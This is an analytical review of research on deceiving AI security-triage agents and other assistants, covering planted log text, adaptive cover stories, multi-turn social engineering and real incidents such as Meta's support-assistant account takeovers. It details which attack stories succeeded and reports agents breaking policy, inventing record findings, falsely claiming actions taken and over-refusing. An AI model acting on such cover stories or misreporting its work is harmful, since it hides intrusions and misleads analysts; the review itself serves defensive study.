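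The models often cited the right events but misjudged them. No answer cited an event missing from the model's input, and when the alert concerned a real attack, 56–68% of the cited events belonged to that attack. Without context about people, the share of all attacks that still reached analysts under flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false alarms. If verdicts depend this much on context about who normally does what, an attacker has good reason to supply their own.

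The sample is too small to rank the models with much confidence. The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day in these tests, far more than a real company of 200 people would see. A real triage model would read many more false alarms for each attack.

### Cover stories and repeated attempts

Canale first planted fixed strings that resembled instructions, including a fake tool call and orders to classify the activity as benign. He compared each case with an otherwise identical one without the text. When the text went into every writable field of the attack's own events, flash-lite closed one case because of it but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's result for plain orders, though the models and logs are quite different.

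He then let an attacker adapt. A second model wrote text for fields that the attacker controls, such as a command line or the written justification for an access request. It saw only the triage model's verdict and could try again. The attacker worked on the cases that the triage model had not already closed unaided:

| Triage model | Closed with no planted text | Others closed after 1 attempt | After 4 attempts | After 8 attempts |
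|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | not tested |

Across both kinds of failure, flash-lite closed about 34 of the 46 attacks and Gemini 4 closed about 8 of the 28. The models made these decisions without the fixed rules that Canale later added to limit what they may close.

The successful texts were cover stories that presented the activity, depending on the field, as debugging that another team had authorised, a routine health check or work covered by a ticket. None contained instructions for the model, so telling it to treat every field as untrusted data offered little protection. The model needed a way to check whether the other team had authorised anything.

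The results after one attempt are probably the most relevant to a real intruder, because Canale's attacker could reword and resubmit the same attack and see the verdict each time, which an intruder in a real network usually can't do. Failed stories also made things worse for the attacker. The model called the case malicious in 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4.

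Retries also helped less than they would if attempts were independent. With a 22% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of eight would succeed about 87% of the time, but the rate against flash-lite was 56%. Attacks on Gemini 4 succeeded in 4 of 24 cases on the first attempt and in no others over the next three. The attacker seems able to explain away some alerts with a good excuse but not others, whichever excuse it tries.

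The stories themselves may not have caused all of these successes. In the tests with fixed strings, Canale reports that verdicts changed at a background rate of about 10%. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of turning a verdict benign, at least one of eight rewordings would succeed 57% of the time, almost exactly the result for flash-lite. That calculation probably overstates the effect of chance, since background changes can go in either direction, but the experiment needed a control in which the attacker tried eight pieces of meaningless text.

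Canale came closest to running a control when he replayed the planted texts against a separate model with 4 billion parameters, which he had trained on labelled alerts. The model closed 28% of the attack prompts when they contained no planted text. It also closed 28% with the fixed strings, which were orders, and 36–40% with the adaptive attacker's texts, which were stories. The stories therefore had a fairly modest effect that the orders lacked, although the attacker had written them for other models.

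### Training that made a small model close more attacks

Canale also trained this small model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether it could replace a commercial one. He began with supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers. He then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each alert and strengthens those that score better than the others. He left some attack types out of the training to test whether it carried over to new ones.

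| Training | Unseen attack types closed | Familiar attack types closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One supervised pass, then GRPO (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |

The reward offers a possible explanation. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack for review earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm for review earned nothing. If the model puts the chance of an attack at $p$, the expected rewards are

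$$\text{close: }(1-p)-p=1-2p \qquad\qquad \text{review: }0.5p$$

and closing pays better whenever $p$ is below 0.4. A model that saw a 35% chance of an attack would do better, by this measure, to close the alert. Unlike REFINE's rule against missing any threat in the development data, Canale's reward allows the model to trade missed attacks for cleared false alarms.

He tested the explanation by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. Closures of unseen attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. GRPO may be part of the reason, because it rescales rewards within each group of answers. When a group contains only two different scores, the size of the gap between them has no effect. The incentive remains a plausible hypothesis.

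The unseen attacks also covered a narrow range, since 56 of the 83 alerts in that test involved someone using emergency access without an emergency. Reinforcement learning helped when the training included all the attack types, cutting wrongful closures from 27% to 16%, though Canale ran that version only once.

These training runs included no planted cover stories, but they are relevant because a model already inclined to close alerts should need less persuasion from an attacker. An organisation that rewards its agent for clearing the queue could make an attacker's job easier without noticing, especially if it tests the agent only on attacks like those in its training data.

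### OpenSec and needless containment

False claims can also make an agent overreact. Containment means cutting off a suspected attack, for example by isolating a computer, blocking a domain or resetting a user's account. An agent that contains the wrong target can shut down a working service, which might be the attacker's goal.

In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models the power to contain threats in a simulated incident. The attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines and tries to take data. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, contain threats and submit a report while the attacker keeps advancing. Every scenario includes planted text. Each model played 40 episodes.

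| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also contained innocent targets. Only 38–54% of their containments came after they had fetched trusted evidence about the target. GPT-5.2 usually began containing targets before it had used a third of its steps.

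The planted text explains only part of this. Barnes counted a violation when an agent used a tool on something named only in the planted text, such as a domain or a computer. Obvious orders produced violations at rates of 0–7%, complex or multilingual text at 0–10%, and text written to fit the incident at 15–25%. GPT-5.2 contained something wrongly in 82.5% of its episodes, but its violations could account for at most 32% of episodes, even if each was a wrong containment in a different episode. A violation could also be harmless, because looking up a planted name in the logs counts as one. Every scenario included planted text, so there is no way to tell how often the models would have overreacted without it.

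The results don't give a suppression rate either, because every episode contains a real attack and the agent has no alert to close. Barnes penalised wrong containment but not a failure to contain, reasoning that an agent should first learn to choose the right targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore looks the most careful of the four models, although it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes.

Models closed too many alerts about real attacks in Canale's tests and contained too many innocent targets in Barnes's. The prompts could account for some of the difference. Canale's included a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, while Barnes's listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it. Canale also ran a simulation in which the system isolated whatever the triage model classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It isolated 16 targets a day, 2 of them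 innocent. In OpenSec, roughly three containments in ten were wrong. The systems differ in too many ways to tell whether the prompts, the models or the scenarios caused the difference.

Agents also over-report when the misleading evidence is accidental. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the security company Legion Security, adds harmless events, such as logins by travelling employees, to simulated company logs. Five agent designs found 82–88% of the signs of an attack, but only 61–72% of what they reported was part of one. An attacker might not need to persuade the agent of anything to hide a real intrusion among false leads.

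### Do the results hold for newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated Pandey and Bhujang's experiment on a 2026 frontier model. OpenSec is in a similar position, and Promptfoo's catalogue entry about it, *Agent Over-Trigger Containment*, lists no independent reproduction. Related tests include newer models, but each measures something slightly different.

The closest experiment is by Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, who tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B on 64 triage cases each. They ran the cases with and without planted text and counted how often a correct severity label became wrong when the text was added. This happened in 19% of cases for Gemini, 22% for Claude and 25% for both Grok and Qwen. These figures are more informative than the 27–56% failure rates, which include cases a model would have got wrong anyway.

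They are still not suppression rates, because they include changes such as "critical" to "high", which is unlikely to close an alert. Each model also answered each case only once, so some labels may have changed by chance. For Qwen with some defences in place, the reported share of labels that the attack spoiled is higher than the share of all wrong labels, which is impossible if both figures cover the same cases.

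Their results also complicate the finding that plain orders no longer work. Explicit attacks, which put a direct cue into the evidence, were on average the strongest of their four types. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a higher success rate in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. The instructions they planted in log fields succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three production models. These attacks had several goals, including hiding activity, raising false alarms and extracting information, so the 83.4% is not a suppression rate. It is still hard to reconcile with Canale's finding that fixed instructions almost always failed. Canale's prompt warned the model about untrusted fields, and differences in attack wording and models probably matter too.

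Results can differ greatly between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to fix faults. When the agents had permission to act, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted commands word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.2% of the time. Running a planted command is a cruder failure than believing a cover story, so Claude's score doesn't show that it would make a safe triage agent. In *The blind sentinel*, the Emerging Evaluations Project tested five open models as SOC summarisers, and planted log text succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs. Pandey and Bhujang's 96% for summaries is therefore not typical of all models and kinds of planted text.

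Most of these experiments also give the planted text directly to the model. In a real SOC, the text first has to pass through software that shortens, splits and reformats log fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster by Seymour at the security conference DEF CON, traces which fields survive ingestion into a production SIEM and examines whether text in them can then steer an agent.

### How much of this carries over to conversation

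Some of these attacks are already split into parts. Karanjai and colleagues divided planted instructions among several log entries to get past filters that check one entry at a time. The attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time, so a model can evidently combine the fragments by itself. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares spread misleading cues over several pieces of evidence in some cases and put them into stored notes in others. These attacks resemble the scattered claims and false precedents described earlier.

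Canale's adaptive attack is more like a conversation because the attacker reacts to each verdict, but the triage model receives each story in a fresh session and never sees the earlier attempts. The attacker in these experiments never starts by answering an easy question truthfully, completing a harmless task or getting the agent to commit to a small point.

It is hard to guess whether such preparation would raise a 17% or 22% success rate. Earlier truthful answers might make a cover story more believable. But a conversation also lets the agent ask which team authorised the work and look for the ticket, and most of Canale's stories made the triage model more suspicious even without questions. Researchers could test the effect by giving the same model the same alert and false claim, with and without the earlier exchanges.

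## Experiments in which an attacker talks to an agent over many turns

Nobody seems to have published a conversational attack on a triage agent, so the closest evidence comes from four studies of agents with other jobs. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on customer-service agents in a simulated shop, and *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on personal assistants that could spend their owners' money. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind CORTEX) studied office assistants that came across planted text during long conversations with their real users. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gave attackers repeated attempts at 21 small tasks, including one in which the agent judged whether an email was safe.

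| Agent | Who talks to it | What it remembers | What counts as success for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's customer service | The attacker | The whole conversation | A forbidden action, or a failure to reach the correct outcome |
| Personal assistant | The attacker, often posing as someone the owner knows | The whole conversation | Any unauthorised payment or leaked login |
| Office assistant | Its real user, while the attacker writes one file, email or web page | The whole conversation | The full harmful action that the planted text aims at |
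| 21 small tasks | The attacker, up to 15 times | Nothing between attempts | A prohibited decision or piece of text in the answer |

These definitions differ too much to compare rates between the studies, and none of the overall rates is a suppression rate.

### Arguing with an agent that knows the rules

The shop agent in TACT-Bench handles refunds, gift cards, account recovery and similar requests. It has a written policy and 33 tools for reading and changing customer records. In every attack, GPT-5.6 Sol plays a customer who tries to get something the policy explicitly forbids. The attacker can't see the policy or the tools, so it has to infer the limits from the agent's replies. It starts with a plausible story, and when the agent refuses, it tries a new tactic, such as claiming that a supervisor has already approved the request. If every tactic fails and the policy allows some alternative,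 the attacker accepts the alternative and asks the agent to carry it out.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran these attacks in two forms. In the plain form, the customer starts the attack right away. In the primed form, the customer first gets an unrelated legitimate task done in the same conversation, such as naming an authorised person to collect an order. The agent fails if it uses a forbidden tool or leaves the records in the wrong state.

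| Model | Failure, plain attack | Forbidden or unauthorised action, plain attack | Failure, primed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 12.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 39.3% | 17.3% | 56.3% |

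More than half of the failures in the 39.3% were less serious. In 22.0% of plain attacks, the agent did nothing forbidden but failed to complete the alternative that the policy allowed. Such cases made up nearly four in five of Claude Opus 4.8's failures. A triage agent that made the equivalent mistake would refuse to close a harmless alert, which wastes an analyst's time but doesn't hide an attack. The other 17.3%, in which the agent did something forbidden, is the better parallel to suppression.

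The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each model faced about 150 plain attacks, made by filling 17 scenarios with nine sets of names and order details each. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues treated the scenario, not the attack, as the unit of analysis, the margin of error on a single model's failure rate was about 18 percentage points.

The same customer model did much worse with other methods than with the prepared stories and tactics. With no prepared method, it made the agents fail in 20.5% of attacks on average. Logical argument gave 21.0%, and gradual escalation from a harmless topic gave 20.3%. The foot-in-the-door technique, which builds on small commitments, reached 25.2%. That is less than 5 points above the result with no prepared method, and the difference could easily be chance with 17 scenarios.

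Those tactics gave the attacker an advantage, though. In the refund scenario, the customer is told that the account lacks the required approval, and several of the prepared tactics target the missing approval. An outsider attacking a SOC would have to find out which missing record was keeping the alert open.

One conversation from that scenario shows that an agent can understand a rule and still break it. The customer wanted a refund as store credit, sent to a new email address. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained that this required prior approval, found none on the account and refused. The customer then claimed that a supervisor had approved it and that the agent's view of the record might be out of date. The agent tested this by issuing the credit, assuming the system would reject it if there was no approval. The system accepted it, and the agent told the customer that the approval must have existed.

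A triage agent could be vulnerable to the same claim, because change records can lag behind the work they describe. If an attacker said "The ticket hasn't synced yet," it would be hard for the agent to disprove this from the conversation alone.

In another conversation, an agent running Mistral Large 3 told a customer that a technician had to inspect a damaged sofa before the shop could send a replacement. The customer agreed to a replacement as if the inspection had already happened. The agent shipped a new sofa and wrote in the record that a technician had declared the old one a total loss. If a triage agent invented a finding like this in its case notes, it would create a false precedent without the attacker having to write one.

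Claude Opus 4.8 was given the same refund story as DeepSeek. It refused every approach over fifteen customer turns, checked the record when the customer asked it to, and then completed the permitted refund.

### An unrelated task before the attack

All six models failed more often when an unrelated task came first, by 17 points on average. Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the completed task builds trust and rapport. They tested two simpler explanations and found little support for either.

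First, primed conversations are longer. Against Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the customer also spread plain attacks over more, shorter turns.

| Attack | Average customer turns | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.4 | 42.2% |
| Plain, spread over more turns | 12.1 | 39.9% |
| Primed | 11.2 | 57.2% |

Extra turns alone did not help the attacker, so length can't account for the rise.

The other possibility is that the agent loses track of the policy by the time the attack starts. To test this, Hashemi Rad and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the whole policy again just before the second task. The combined failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat worse with the reminder and Gemini somewhat better. About nine in ten conversations ended the same way in both runs.

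That still doesn't establish that trust is the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new instructions and customer records for the primed attacks, so the added task isn't the only difference between them and the plain attacks. A good control would start with an unrelated task that went badly or gave the agent no reason to like the customer. The existing data can't provide that control because the agents almost never failed the first task. Where the records could show the outcome, the agents completed the task in 1,621 conversations and left it undone in 4.

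The rise is also very uneven. Failures went from 7.4% to 90.8% in the promotion-credit scenario, from 33.3% to 95.8% in the trade-in scenario, and from 22.2% to 75.4% in the missing-item scenario. These three scenarios account for about two thirds of the total increase. The median increase was only 6.5 points, and failures fell slightly in three other scenarios. In some scenarios the agents already failed more than 90% of the time, which left little room for an increase, but a general increase in trust should still have raised failure rates more evenly. Something specific to the three scenarios, or to how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, probably contributed.

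It is also unclear which kind of failure increased, because the breakdown in the first table covers only plain attacks. Some of the extra failures may be cases in which the agent never completed a permitted outcome. A cautious reading is that an earlier legitimate task can make an agent considerably more likely to fail in some situations, but nobody has established why.

### Longer conversations and familiar colleagues

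In ClawSafety, an assistant works for a real user over as many as 64 turns and at some point reads a file, email or web page written by the attacker, who never joins the conversation. Attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between.

On a sample of eight cases from a finance office, Wei and colleagues varied the length of the conversation:

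| Length of conversation | Success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 20 turns | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 40 turns | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| 64 turns | 77.5% | 95.0% |

They suggest that the assistant learns the team's habits and relationships over a longer conversation and becomes more willing to follow instructions from sources it trusts. If so, an attacker could benefit from trust that the real user has built up.

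But the longer conversations also gave the assistant more chances to fail. In the 64-turn version, the user spends the last 16 turns asking for summaries, email drafts and checklists, any of which could contain the secret or false value the attacker is after. A ten-turn version can't include that many requests. The sample is also tiny, and eight all-or-nothing results can't produce a rate of 77.5%. Every figure in the table is consistent with a total of 40, such as five secrets in each of eight cases, though that is a guess.

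Spreading the same request over more turns made no difference to the shop agents. The content of the turns may therefore matter more than their number. For a triage agent that keeps a long chat with an analyst, the worrying case is an attacker's email that enters near the end of a conversation full of legitimate work.

The other test varied whether the files in the workspace identified colleagues by name or only by job title. In eight cases from a team that runs computer systems, the attacker tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to include five secrets per case in its output. The attacker's text was identical in both versions, but the assistant leaked all 40 secrets when the files gave names and 19 when they gave only job titles. Wei and colleagues explain that the assistant could match the sender's name to a known colleague only in the version with names.

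That is a large effect, measured on eight cases and one model. It supports the earlier point about true details that are easy to check. A SOC can hardly remove names from its tickets and logs, so it would have to stop the agent from treating a familiar name as proof of who wrote the message.

Seniority seemed to matter less than whether the request fitted the sender's job. In one case, a message that appeared to come from the treasurer succeeded, while one from the higher-ranking finance chief failed. An attacker might get further by posing as the engineer on call than as the head of security.

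Three more cases varied only the grammar of a planted web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated two pages that told it to update a record as suspicious, but accepted a third that only reported a mismatch. Canale's triage models also resisted orders and sometimes accepted cover stories. Three cases are weak evidence on their own, but finding the same pattern in two such different systems makes it more credible.

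### Attacks measured in money

In an experiment by He and colleagues, an AI assistant operates a simulated phone and computer with more than 30 applications for payments, shopping, work and travel. The assistant can send money and look up passwords for its owner. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, can only send messages from outside, often posing as a relative or colleague. It chats to build trust, introduces a problem, asks for a small sum and then asks for larger ones. The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, draw on real fraud cases.

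| Model | Success, Chinese | Success, English | Average loss per Chinese task | Suspicious points checked, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | not tested | ¥67 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | ¥142 | 17.9% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | ¥864 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | ¥1,207 | 11.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | ¥1,413 | 15.1% |
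| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | ¥1,932 | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | ¥1,737 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | ¥3,094 | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | ¥2,739 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% |

Models with similar attack success rates can have very different losses. In Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5 gave in about equally often, but Kimi lost six times as much. None of the triage experiments used an equivalent measure, which would weight each suppressed alert by the damage that followed.

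Every conversation begins with trust building, so these results can't show how much it helped the attacker. In the failures, assistants often paid a trivial sum first and then much larger ones, judging each request separately without tracking the total. An intruder who needs several alerts closed would benefit if a triage agent also judged each request separately.

The assistants rarely checked what the attacker told them. In Chinese, they checked on average at about 14.5% of the points in a task where a check would make sense. Checking more often did not guarantee safety, since DeepSeek-v4 checked by far the most and still fell for three in four attacks.

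He and colleagues also varied how well the attacker's story could be checked. At the two easier levels, relatives answer the phone and truthfully deny the story. At the third, nobody is reachable, and at the fourth, the attacker's accomplices answer and confirm it. Attacks succeeded much more often at the third level, and He and colleagues conclude that open channels for verification are the main defence.

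That conclusion goes too far, because from the third level on, the attacker also knows much more about the victim and makes five to eight requests instead of one to three. An attack counts as successful if any one request succeeds. If each request had an independent 10% chance, an attacker who made two would succeed 19% of the time and one who made six would succeed 47% of the time, even if no channel were closed. The assistants also seldom made the check that was removed, so it would be odd if losing it mattered so much.

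In these studies, the fourth level most closely resembles a case where an intruder controls the mailbox that receives the "was this you?" question. In some conversations, the assistant called a relative, heard the accomplice confirm the story and then proceeded with more confidence.

Attacks can also have a low success rate because the assistant refuses nearly everything. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of legitimate requests in a separate test. Adding a safety instruction cut the success rate of attacks on it from 18.1% to 0.6% in Chinese and from 43.1% to 16.3% in English, but it then refused 55% of legitimate requests. A triage agent that escalated almost every alert could get a similarly low rate but would be of little use.

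Some assistants also claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims across 160 Chinese tasks. This could be a serious problem in a SOC where an analyst relies on the agent's write-up, because the analyst couldn't tell from the write-up which checks the agent actually ran.

Adding explicit orders to the attacker's messages raised the success rate in Chinese from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, which apparently became more careful once it recognised an injection. A model's good score on prompt injection tests is therefore weak evidence of how it handles an attacker who lies but gives no orders. Results in one language also may not carry over to another. Workplace attacks, the most relevant group for a SOC, succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

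### Trying again after a refusal

Jain and colleagues studied attackers that learn from failed attempts. In each contest, the attacker had up to 15 rounds. It saw the agent's earlier answers and some feedback on how they scored, while the agent started every round in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests. The agents had no tools and only produced an answer.

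| Successes up to round | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test with only one attempt would have found these agents almost perfectly safe. The gap between the first and later rounds exists partly because Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. Canale's attacker did far better on its first attempt, so the first-round success rate is not always near zero.

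Persistence alone doesn't seem to explain the later successes. In a separate test on three tasks, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the agent's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but couldn't see this history won none of 36. This is good evidence that learning from the replies helps the attacker. A thief answering a triage agent's questions would get replies, but someone who plants text in a log usually wouldn't.

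Of the agents tested in these studies, the email analyst is the closest to one that triages alerts. The attacker writes an email that appears to come from a vendor, and wins if the agent rates it safe in an answer that also contains a particular domain name. Attackers won 3 of 45 contests, or about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 won 3 of its 15 contests as the attacker, and the other two models won none of their 30. The measured rate may be slightly too low, because an answer that called the email safe without mentioning the domain would not count. Against gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model, the attacker won 11 of 50 contests.

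This is a kind of suppression, since the agent clears a message it should have flagged. But the agent kept no memory of earlier attempts, so the attacker could not build trust. The 7% measures how well rewording and resubmitting an email works.

Models differed widely in how often they gave in to false authority. In one task, the agent decided which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker supplied forged reviewer scores. In a larger follow-up with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the paper in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Opus was the weakest of the three on another task, where it leaked a password in 38 of 60 contests. An average over many tasks can hide the weakness an attacker would use, so an organisation choosing a triage model would want results specifically on false claims of approval.

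### When memory helps the agent and when it helps the attacker

Jain and colleagues also ran contests in which the agent kept the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked three models on three tasks, with instructions written either for an agent that forgets or for one that remembers. These are its wins out of 54 in each condition:

| Attacker's instructions | Agent forgets | Agent remembers |
|---|---|---|
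| Written for an agent that forgets | 31 | 17 |
| Written for an agent that remembers | 2 | 8 |

In the top row, memory appears to be a strong defence, as it cuts the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. This is probably because an agent with memory can see the earlier failed attempts and any contradictions between them. The attacker was at a further disadvantage because its instructions were written as if each attempt would look new to the agent.

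However, almost all of the benefit came from one task, in which the agent had to list action items from a meeting without including a certain account number. Attackers won 13 of 18 contests against the agent without memory and 1 of 18 against the agent with memory. On the task with forged reviewer scores, they won 5 of 18 in both conditions. These results show no sign that memory protects an agent from false claims of authority, which are the more relevant danger for triage.

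In the bottom row, the agent that remembered did worse, but the difference between 2 and 8 could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.09). Both numbers are low, so instructions written for an agent that remembers seem to have made the attacker weaker in general. Comparing the 8 wins with the 31 doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because both the agent and the attacker's instructions changed.

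The result from the repeated attempts is compatible with TACT-Bench, even though an earlier exchange made the agents in TACT-Bench easier to attack. Hashemi Rad and colleagues changed what the shop agents remembered. They didn't compare remembering with forgetting, because the agents remembered the conversation in both the plain and the primed attacks. The earlier exchange gave those agents a successful task to remember, while the agents in the repeated attempts remembered a series of requests they had refused.

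An invented example shows how remembering or forgetting earlier stories can affect an agent's suspicion. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% estimate that it is talking to an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. It then rejects three stories, each three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest person. The odds rise to 27 to 9, or a 75% chance of an attacker. An agent that forgets the earlier stories returns to 10% before each new one.

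Now suppose the agent has instead completed a harmless task for this person, and it assumes that honest people are twice as likely as attackers to request such a task. Its estimate of the chance that the person is an attacker drops from 10% to about 5%. If attackers request harmless tasks as often as honest people do, the estimate should have stayed at 10%. An agent that forgot past interactions would avoid this mistake, but it would also forget the stories it had rejected.

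This helps explain the small difference in Boots between agents that kept their dialogue and agents that started afresh. Whether memory helps probably depends on what the attacker has put into it. An agent gains nothing useful from remembering earlier turns if the attacker made no suspicious request before the decisive one.

This suggests a compromise in which the agent keeps a record of rejected claims and gives no credit for good behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested it on a triage agent. It could backfire if an employee's honest but mistaken answer counted against them on every later alert.

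### What carries over to alert triage

The results from the shop and the personal assistants apply most directly to a triage agent that questions employees by chat. They matter less for an agent that reads each alert once and never writes to anyone, because an attacker can reach that agent only through repeated attempts and planted text.

Even a triage agent that converses with users would usually give an attacker fewer turns than these experiments did. The shop customers averaged 8 to 12 turns. The personal assistants took about 38 rounds on average to recognise the attack, a figure that counts conversations in which they never recognised it at the maximum length. A question about a sign-in may take two or three messages, and a SOC can limit the exchange to that. The limit helps less if an intruder can answer questions about several alerts and the agent remembers all the exchanges.

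The task is also different. The shop agents had an explicit rule against what the customer wanted, and the three most recent models took a forbidden or unauthorised action in only 6–13% of plain attacks. A triage agent has no rule against closing an alert it believes is harmless, which could make the attack easier. But it can search the logs for evidence that contradicts the attacker's story, and finding evidence is its main job.

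How much this helps depends on whether the agent checks. The personal assistants could have checked the claims they received but mostly didn't. Triage agents routinely search more, but those in ALERT-BENCH did no extra checking before dismissing an alert. A believable answer from the employee might also lead them to stop early.

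## Attacks and red-team tests on deployed assistants

The assistants in this section were commercial products or ran in live environments. Criminals deceived some of them, and researchers or hired testers deceived the others. The cases show that assistants outside simulations act on false claims about who is asking and what that person is allowed to do. They can't show how often this happens, because the accounts rarely give the number of failed attempts. They also can't show whether such claims would have changed a triage verdict, because no account includes a triage agent's verdict on an alert.

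| Case | Agent | How the attacker reached it | Exchanges | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers (crime) | Meta's support assistant | Support chat | A few messages | Start a password reset |
| TeamPCP intrusions (crime) | Coding assistants and security scanners | Prompt injection | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mandiant's test | A company's internal coding assistant | Apparently direct conversation | Not reported | Copy and upload the company's code |
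| Slack test | A security assistant and a developers' assistant | Workplace chat | Not reported | Use email, code and meeting tools, post to all staff |
| *Agents of Chaos* | General-purpose assistants | Chat and email | Varied, some long | Run commands, send email, edit their own memory |
| Agentjacking | Developers' coding agents | A planted error report | None | Run commands on the developer's computer |
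| GhostJacking | Coding agents asked to review alerts | Planted log entries and alerts | None | Change domain settings or run commands |

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Over the last weekend of May, hackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images.

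Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which the hackers claimed to show their method. In the video, the attacker used a connection that appeared to be near the target's home town, asked for a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. They then asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the code was enough to reset the password.

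The attacker's only deception was claiming to own the account. They did not try to build trust, and the video as described shows no resistance that would have made this necessary.

Accounts of the cause differ. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to a software bug. It states that the support tool "functioned as intended" but that separate code failed to check whether the email address matched the one on the account.

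The explanation that this was an ordinary bug is plausible, though Meta has an obvious interest in giving it. A model can't verify from a chat who owns an account, however sceptical it is, so the check has to happen outside the model. Meta also plans to repair that check before relaunching the tool. However, the letter doesn't fully match the video. It describes the system sending a reset link to an unknown address but doesn't mention the assistant linking a new address to the account.

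If Meta is right, a model more resistant to persuasion might not have prevented the takeovers. An intruder who used a nearby connection might also never set off a SOC's foreign sign-in alert.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels. The fraudulent resets may have gone unnoticed for six weeks because each one looked like a completed support request. The method may be older than the breach, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

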